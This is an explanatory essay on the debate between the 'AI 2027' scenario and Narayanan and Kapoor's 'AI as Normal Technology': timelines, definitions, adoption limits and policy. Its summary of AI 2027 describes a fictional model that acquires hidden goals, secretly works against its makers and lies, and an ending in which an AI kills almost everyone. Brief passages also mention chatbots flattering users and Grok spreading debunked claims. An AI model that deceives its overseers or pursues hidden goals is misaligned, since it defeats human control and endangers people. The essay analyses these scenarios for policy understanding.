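# AI as a normal technology, and how policymakers and corporate leaders see AI

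## Two accounts of AI and the questions that divide them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. Governments and companies now have to decide how much to base their plans on AI, and their advisers disagree about how large a change it will bring and, even more, about how soon. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and institutions in charge throughout. Others expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI and to transform the world soon afterwards. Two texts published in April 2025 set out these views at length, and both reached far more readers than their authors had expected.

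### The two texts of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released on 3 April, presents the expectation of fast progress as a story with dated events. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. His co-authors, according to the project's *About Us* page, are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecasts chip production; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material to make it readable. They drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which players act out the moves of companies and governments) and comments from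 more than 100 people.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its training methods improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In late 2026 a cheap version of its model throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. Chinese spies steal a newer model in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", a system that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The company runs 200,000 copies, but its research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because coding is one of several bottlenecks and experiments still need scarce computing power. Research is 10 times as fast by June and about 50 times as fast by September. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence,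 which *AI 2027* defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027.

By that autumn, OpenBrain's best model has acquired goals in training that differ from the ones its makers wrote down, and it secretly works against them. A memo about this leaks to the press. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company leaders and government officials votes to keep using the model. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, later models win the trust of the American government, and in 2030 an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, and researchers catch the model lying, shut it down and replace it with models whose reasoning they can read. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is the better choice but does not offer either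 ending as a plan.

In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to prevent misunderstandings about its dates. At publication, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work), but their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even where a given detail is unlikely. The scenario is best read as one worked example of a fast future, so being off by a month here or there counts for little against it, while the absence of the feedback loop it describes would count for a great deal.

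Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but stayed under human control. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because researchers must improve the methods, companies must build usable products on them, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not produce a sudden change in the economy. They foresee a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, people and organisations are still in control, and controlling AI makes up a growing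 share of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They do not try to predict what comes after it, arguing that someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also say that they are stating a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument. All this makes it difficult to compare the two texts' accuracy, since *AI 2027* makes month-by-month predictions while *AI as Normal Technology* mostly gives a timescale.

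At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The two teams then published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still bungle booking a flight to Paris in 2029. They also thought the world at the start of 2029 would probably look much as it did when they wrote.

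The two sides disagree about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see current systems as precursors to AI that can do virtually everything a person can, and expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. In April, their respective median dates for such a system were 2028, 2031 and 2031; they later moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build such a system in a laboratory at all. They argue that it would have to learn from the real world, and that this would determine how fast it could develop.

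### What the words mean

People in this debate often use the same word for different things, and some of the disagreement is no more than that.

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, as distinct from what people use it for. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of its business customers, suggests that the two can be only loosely related. For 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing, the study compared how much a new model had improved on typical test tasks with how much the department's share of requests to OpenAI's most advanced models grew. The correlation was 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. With only 19 data points, a correlation this size could be due to chance.

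*AGI* is the most troublesome term. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one definition, a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks, and object that the set of such tasks keeps changing, because once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people turn to other work. The joint essay used the stricter phrase "strong AGI", for systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Companies can use the term more loosely. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI regarded its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the start of the "AGI era". A year earlier, both teams had written that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. OpenAI's announcement contradicts that forecast only if it meant strong AGI, so a date for AGI is of little use unless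 the person giving it defines the term.

*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of it incoherent, while Kokotajlo's team sees superintelligence as the thing to prepare for.

*Transformative AI* is AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, at whatever speed. The two camps are closer on this point than their reputations suggest. *AI 2027* opens by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI was perhaps on the scale of electricity or the various industrial revolutions, but objected to the idea that such a change could happen in a year or two.

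A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Putting AI in this class is a claim about its breadth and leaves open how dangerous it is. Some writers hold that AI belongs in more than one class. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, to earlier waves of computing in how it spreads, and to nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes.

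### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The chatbots of 2023 answered questions, often wrongly. The AI systems now in dispute write and repair software, operate a computer and work through long problems in many steps. Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, several Gemini 4 models from Google and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, about the length of several long novels. By Anthropic's own figures, it scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which sets tasks on a computer desktop, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, when it may use tools. The same table gives it 51.4% on AutomationBench,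 behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%. Anthropic also offers a version with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it largely restricts to organisations it has verified.

AI companies are releasing new models quickly. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Business use is shifting towards the stronger models. OpenAI found that weekly requests to its large reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Narayanan does not dispute the progress. He told Persuasion that AI already writes most code, but argued that this has not made software engineers obsolete. The evidence in the two paragraphs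 above is compatible with both accounts.

### Four questions

Whether AI is a big deal is better treated as four questions: what AI can do, how fast that changes society, how dangerous it is, and what should be done about it. Much of the confusion comes from giving them a single answer.

The two teams agreed about what AI will be able to do in the next few years but disagreed about strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about how fast society changes. Their argument does not depend on AI being weak, since they hold that its effects would be slow even if researchers could speed up progress in methods without limit. Kokotajlo's team thinks the pace depends on the loop in which AI improves AI. The joint essay calls alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and expectations, unsolved, and both teams think current AI should not control critical systems.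 If alignment fails, Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards will help to manage the effects of AI, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

That difference shapes the policies each side recommends, though both want independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise inside government. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kokotajlo wants to delay superintelligence. He set out a way to do so in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than the single year it might take on the present course. The plan he was describing calls for an international deal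 and a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

People who agree with one account on one question often agree with it on the others, but they need not. A hypothetical deputy minister might expect AGI by 2032 but think the economy will change slowly, because her own ministry needed nine years to replace its payroll software. She might also expect serious misuse, because a gang that wants to break into a hospital's computers has no procurement rules to follow and no staff to retrain. She would respond with ordinary regulation: licences, inspections, liability for damage, and a duty to report incidents. A pollster who asked only when she expects AGI would group her with *AI 2027*, but asking only about the economy or regulation would put her with Narayanan and Kapoor.

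Her position depends on what she means by AGI. If she means a system that matches people on tests of most cognitive work, her four answers are reasonably consistent. If she means strong AGI, in use across the country by 2032, both teams would say she can no longer safely assume that change will be slow. Such a system would by definition be at least as good as top humans at adapting to new tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that its arrival within a decade would mean their view had failed.

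### Why the beliefs of officials and executives matter

A policymaker's beliefs about AI matter because she has to act on them before anyone knows whether they are true. A bill drafted in 2026 will still be law in the 2030s, and students who enter a training scheme now will look for work then. Narayanan told Persuasion that the right response depends heavily on how fast the transformation is assumed to be. If it takes a year or two, retraining is pointless because it can't work fast enough, and only measures on the scale of a universal basic income would be adequate. If it takes decades, ordinary policies have time to work, although he admits that governments are slow to use them. With social media, research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the harm.

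Preparing for the wrong account of AI could do serious harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear the opposite error. In their story, most politicians and officials underestimate the pace of progress well into 2027. When a committee of ten finally decides what to do, a difference of two votes separates the ending in which almost everyone dies from the one in which people keep control. The story is fiction and proves nothing about how a real committee would behave, but it explains why they have worked so hard to reach people in office. Congressional staffers and researchers from the leading AI companies have played their tabletop exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor have also advised policymakers for years.

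Executives face the same problem with shorter deadlines. A company that expects AI to do the work of junior programmers by 2028 has reason to stop hiring them in 2026. If the forecast proves wrong, the company will be short of experienced engineers some years later. The graduates it turned away will have lost those years whether or not the forecast was right.

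## What it means to call AI a normal technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true as AI becomes far more capable, and that its large effects will take decades. They prescribe that people stay in control of AI, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

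### Accepting one claim without the others

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept the description of today's AI as a normal technology, but they reject the prediction that it will remain one, and with it much of the prescription. In the joint essay for Asterisk, they agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and added in a footnote that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as systems come to match top humans at most jobs.

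The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the prediction, noting that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. But he thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, and acknowledged that many readers combine these views. Their own account of the two arguments explains why a person can consistently hold both views. Their economic argument depends on how slowly organisations change, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Their argument about misuse therefore has to rest on whether AI helps attackers more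 than defenders and how well society prepares.

The prescription is harder to accept alone. An official who expects superintelligence might still oppose licences for AI developers because she thinks no government could enforce them. She would have more trouble supporting the proposal to make powerful models widely available, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

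The prediction also depends on the prescription. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think human choices could still produce very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to AI systems, so they are recommending those limits as well as describing them. If companies and governments removed the limits, the forecast could fail even if its account of how technology usually spreads was correct. An official who takes the forecast as a reason to do nothing has therefore misunderstood it.

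### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology". They kept the word "normal", which has misled many readers, to mark their disagreement with people who see AI as an exception to everything known about earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal but still expect it to change work substantially. By their own account, their expectations are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicted that people would do most knowledge work through generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), as they now do through the internet, and that most human tasks would consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Others use "normal" in its everyday sense. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk published in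 his newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel told an audience of historians that people were taking up generative AI in an entirely normal, even boring, way. He was describing the first few years of use, and a technology taken up in this way could still have very large effects later.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. Chatbot companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that some users suffered from chatbots that flattered and agreed with them. The AI-driven election manipulation that many people had expected did not materialise. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. They conclude that institutions will have to react to effects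 that nobody foresaw, which makes their task harder than either side's forecasts suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor were most puzzled by the response to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Many users found it disappointing, and interest in the essay surged. They thought this was a bad reason to agree with them. Their argument never depended on AI being weak, so a poor model does not support it and a breakthrough would not undermine it. They also thought GPT-5 was better than its reputation. It automated the choice of when to use a slower "thinking" model, which hardly any ChatGPT users had been selecting for themselves. They saw this as the unglamorous work of making a usable product. By the same reasoning, the test scores of the much stronger models of late 2026 do not by themselves count against the thesis.

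A normal technology can also do great harm. The Industrial Revolution crowded people into cities and brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and socialism and Marxism arose in response. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list comparable dangers from AI, including mass surveillance, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They argue that if AI is normal, these dangers matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate discussion of AI safety, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

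### Who decides what a technology does

These corrections follow from their rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own properties determine how society changes. History gives good reason to reject it. People who live near a nuclear reactor bear the risk of an accident, and in many countries a public backlash severely limited nuclear power, regardless of what was technically possible. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility, and the standards that now seem natural took a long time to develop.

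Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the notion that AI could itself be an agent that determines its future. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think advanced AI will pursue aims of its own. This part of the rejection of determinism is therefore a disputed premise, and the history of technology cannot show that it is right, because nobody had reason to ask whether a dynamo or a car might have aims.

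### Hard cases

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The word describes how society copes with a change and implies little about the change's size. In his interview with Narayanan for Persuasion, Yascha Mounk objected that a change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan replied that ordinary policy can still cope with it. The internet offers a modest example. In 2000, before it had reorganised much of the economy, the United States passed an ordinary law that made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people to trust online transactions.

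Nuclear weapons are not a normal technology in this sense. Countries raced to build them, but there was no similar race in nuclear power, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They exclude military AI from their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics, so a defence ministry cannot rely on the essay for reassurance about AI weapons.

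Kapoor and Narayanan deny in the guide that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, but in their reply to Thompson they use "abnormal", in quotation marks, for technologies that governments have treated as exceptional, with nuclear weapons as the example. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual processes of government. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, so similar controls would keep eroding. This is a good reason to doubt that the controls would work, but it does not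 show that AI is normal, because a technology could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and harder to contain.

It is harder to say whether an AI that does most research unaided would count as normal technology. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take on a gradually larger role in AI development, where developers already rely on it heavily. An AI that reached this point gradually, and whose discoveries still had to go through trials, factories and regulators, would fit their description. In the guide, they say that even AI that improves itself would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

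At some point the label stops being informative. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor would regard an AI capable of running Apple as a conscious being with a claim to legal rights, and finds it hard to see its arrival as anything but the appearance of a new humanlike form of life. Even if such an AI were not conscious and took 40 years to arrive, it would be hard to describe an AI that sets a large company's strategy as a tool that people control. The closest Narayanan and Kapoor come to an answer is the joint essay's position that their framework might remain useful on a gradual route to strong AGI, but that no one can usefully plan for the end of that route.

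Whether AI is normal therefore depends on both speed and control. Both teams agree that strong AGI within a decade would be abnormal. The essay's reasoning implies that it would also be abnormal if companies adopted AI for consequential tasks too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. Narayanan and Kapoor say they had seen no example of this by April 2025, but that the rate of adoption needs watching.

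### Whether the thesis can fail

The normal technology thesis survives both a disappointing model and a breakthrough, so readers may suspect that nothing could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor add to this suspicion in the guide by calling the thesis a very weak claim that is "almost tautological" to those who share it. Its core, they say, is that a long chain of cause and effect leads from a new capability to any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Few people would deny this, but they state it because those who expect superintelligence do deny it, or at least expect the chain to become very short.

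In the essay, though, they say they have tried to make predictions that can be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The main ones are below. The observations on the right are not theirs, but follow from the wording of each prediction.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. | Hospitals and courts hand such tasks to the newest AI within a few years. |
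| Economic effects will be gradual and reach different sectors at different times. | Companies in many sectors automate much of their work at about the same time. |
| AI will take a gradually larger part in AI research. | Research suddenly speeds up once AI can do it without people. |
| AI will far surpass people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks. | AI far surpasses experts in most professional work. |
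| AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. | AI forecasts are clearly better over a large set of questions. |
| AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. | AI talks people into costly choices that skilled human persuaders cannot. |
| More and more human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to pay. | Companies profit from unsupervised AI and cut the staff who oversee it. |

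The joint essay adds a longer forecast, that for at least the next 50 years people will outperform the best AI in many jobs.

These predictions are specific enough to test, but some would take much longer to test than others. Experiments could test the ones about forecasting and persuasion within a year or two. The verdict would depend heavily on how "meaningfully" is defined, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience. They also argue in the guide that better AI makes human forecasters better, so a fair test would have to fix in advance which tools the humans may use. The economic predictions are clearer but could take decades to confirm.

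One prediction could fail without refuting the others. If AI turned out to be far better than people at persuasion, the case for human control would be much weaker, but the case for slow economic change would be largely unaffected. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be broadly wrong than slightly wrong. The most decisive evidence against their thesis would be the arrival of strong AGI, and by then it would be late to start preparing.

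*On different worldviews*, a newsletter post, describes the thesis as closer to a null hypothesis, the default assumption that researchers keep until evidence counts against it, than to a position in its own right. This seems about right, and it is a milder criticism than the charge of tautology, since evidence can overturn a null hypothesis. The law scholar Paul Ohm considers it a strength. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend work they admire, he praised the phrase for putting the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but it is less reliable for deciding what to do, because a government may have good reason to prepare for something it considers unlikely if the damage would be great enough.

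### Objections to the word

Some critics accept much of the argument but object to the name. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman called himself deeply sympathetic but worried that "normal" implies AI behaves in understandable ways, as earlier technologies did. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to most questions, including ones about the weather. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci traced this to the system prompt, the instructions that the company sends to the chatbot with each user's question. But her evidence was Grok's own account of those instructions, which Zuckerman pointed out Grok could have made up. When Zuckerman learned to program more than 40 years ago, a surprising result meant that the programmer had made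 a mistake, whereas even the makers of a large AI model may struggle to say what went wrong.

The guide's distinction between "normal" and "predictable" answers only part of Zuckerman's objection, because it concerns AI's effects on society and Zuckerman is writing about the machine itself. Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reply in the essay. They agree that complex models are hard to understand and test, and say this is a major reason why hospitals and other cautious users adopt them slowly. But Grok's day of public misbehaviour shows that this difficulty does not slow every use. It also makes human control harder wherever a company chooses not to wait. Zuckerman's objection is therefore more of a problem for the essay's prescription than for its prediction about speed.

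The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both camps miss what is strange about AI. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to markets and bureaucracies. A market condenses what millions of people know and want into prices, and a bureaucracy sorts complicated lives into categories that officials can act on. Language models do something similar with the written record of human culture. All three are vast, impersonal systems for processing information, but people are so used to the older two that they no longer notice how odd they are. Drawing on the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Farrell suggests that the great rupture some people expect from AI began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on.

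Farrell accepts that change will be slow, but he attributes this to political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit from them. He objects that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have little specific to say about them. That is fair, though he offers few forecasts himself and says the social sciences are not ready to supply them. His approach adds questions that the normal technology view leaves out, such as how AI will change the way a ministry classifies the people it serves. He thinks his approach is easier to reach from that view than from *AI 2027*.

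Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, rejects the word "normal". In her 23 November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asked what had changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*. She suspects that people have grown used to false claims about AI, and does not think that it has begun to work as advertised. In her view, calling AI normal places it in a story of inevitable progress and hides the fact that companies, governments and armed forces choose which technologies to build. She draws on David Noble's history of factory automation, in which he argued that engineers tend to serve their employers' interests.

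Part of this criticism is misplaced. As Jotwell's reviewer points out, the book's charge of snake oil was aimed at software that claims to predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, and Narayanan and Kapoor were already optimistic about generative AI. Watters also takes "normal" to mean mundane, and she is closer to them on inevitability than she acknowledges, since they insist that people can shape what AI becomes. But they write mostly about how to spread AI well, so their work is less help to a teacher deciding whether her school should use it at all. A label that groups AI with electricity does make refusal sound eccentric. Ohm likes the label but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and give too little attention to the few investors and companies that stand to profit from AI. They do list concentrated power among the main dangers and give it as a reason to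 spread control of AI more widely. Ohm wants governments to confront that power directly, and he finds the remedies in their later essays, such as early-warning systems and more money for research, too mild to do that.

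## Why the effects of AI might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change, which they have since applied to law and software engineering, comes down to five premises.

1. AI changes the economy and society when people use it, so a capability that nobody uses changes nothing.
2. Widespread use takes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society).
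3. Each of these stages has its own speed limits, which cap how fast it can go.
4. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in laws, safety tests, habits and the way organisations work.
5. Better models alone therefore do not remove them.

All five could hold whether the delay is six months or forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on the history of electricity, computers and the internet, so their forecast depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

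The first premise, that the effects of AI come mainly from its use and not from its development, is close to a truism for economic benefits. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to risks, which is easier to dispute. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without selling it to anybody, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, so a loop in which AI improves AI would need only one adopter.

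### The four stages

In their World Bank slides, Kapoor and Narayanan give an example and a way of measuring progress for each stage. The table combines these with the speed limits from the slides and the essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is scarce |
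| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps people do their work | Products are unreliable and have to improve through real use |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn; mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

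The claim that invention will be slow is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and their conclusion depends on it least. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's leading models, for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers publish a great many papers, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. Yet models have improved rapidly in that time, so any shortage of new ideas has not held them back much so far.

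Innovation can be slow even when the method is good. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology lets them drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives improves the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that this loop took more than two decades because a crash, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone. They expect milder versions of the problem in most industries. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learns elsewhere. The comparison with cars fits best where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. A programmer can run and test new code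 in seconds, which may be one reason AI has advanced furthest in software.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption is software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. They collected about 50 uses of such software and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods with a small number of hand-picked variables. They think safety is a major reason. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to predict diagnoses that doctors had already made. This is a good reason for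 a hospital to wait before it buys a complex model, although some hospitals were already using this one on real patients.

A product's effects can fall short of expectations even after everyone has adopted it, as *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) shows for American law. The paper begins with the rules that forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated. New York provides a tick-box form, but it includes questions such as whether the defendant wishes to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and, fearing prosecution, asked a federal court for protection. The court granted it, but an appeals court overturned the order. A chatbot could easily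 explain the form, but whoever offered it might face the same legal risk.

Even without those rules, clients might not save money, because a lawsuit is a contest. If both sides' lawyers become twice as productive, each can file twice as many motions, and neither client is better off. Curl and his co-authors compare this to the digitisation of documents. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant records. Search software should have made this cheaper, but lawyers responded by demanding more records from their opponents or by handing over excessive numbers of their own. Among America's 200 largest companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and his co-authors caution that the evidence is too thin to blame digitisation for the rise. Still, their mechanism is plausible, and it is worse than a delay, because AI could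 spread to every law firm in the country without making it any cheaper to win a case.

Judges would be the next constraint. The law scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will multiply the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, which Curl and his co-authors call a very rough but conservative estimate. Courts could keep up by handing more decisions to AI, but Curl and his co-authors want people to stay involved, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. States also differ in how tightly they regulate who may provide legal services. Arizona abolished its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of providers authorised under its new system rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment but then raised its requirements, and the number of providers there fell from 39 to 11. Legislatures and courts can evidently loosen or tighten these limits within a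 few years.

### Why test scores are a poor guide to usefulness

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test-takers on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this is very weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The exam tests how well people recall and apply rules, which language models do well, and puts much less weight on practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. This is a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

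Benchmarks are worst at measuring the most valuable work. Sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers, so a benchmark can score it. Preparing court filings has no single right answer, since good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. Some forecasts also rely on tasks that are easy to score. The forecasting website Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. An official who read only the headline might conclude that physicists will soon be redundant, but the forecast was only about exam questions.

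Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what AI can do from what it does reliably, and call the difference the *capability-reliability gap*. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, gets each step right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Real agents do better because they catch some of their own errors, but the calculation shows why a usable product can come years after an impressive demonstration.

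This gap lies mostly inside the AI system, so better models can close it. It is a reason to expect slow change only while it lasts, whereas a licensing law would still apply to a perfect model. In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published a paper with Stephan Rabanser on how to quantify the gap, and in April they and many co-authors introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. Better tests would show more clearly what AI can do for a skilled user, but testing a model can't show how quickly a hospital will change its procedures.

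### What happened when factories got electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David thought people could have said the same of electricity in 1900. His paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

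Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet by David's figures, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

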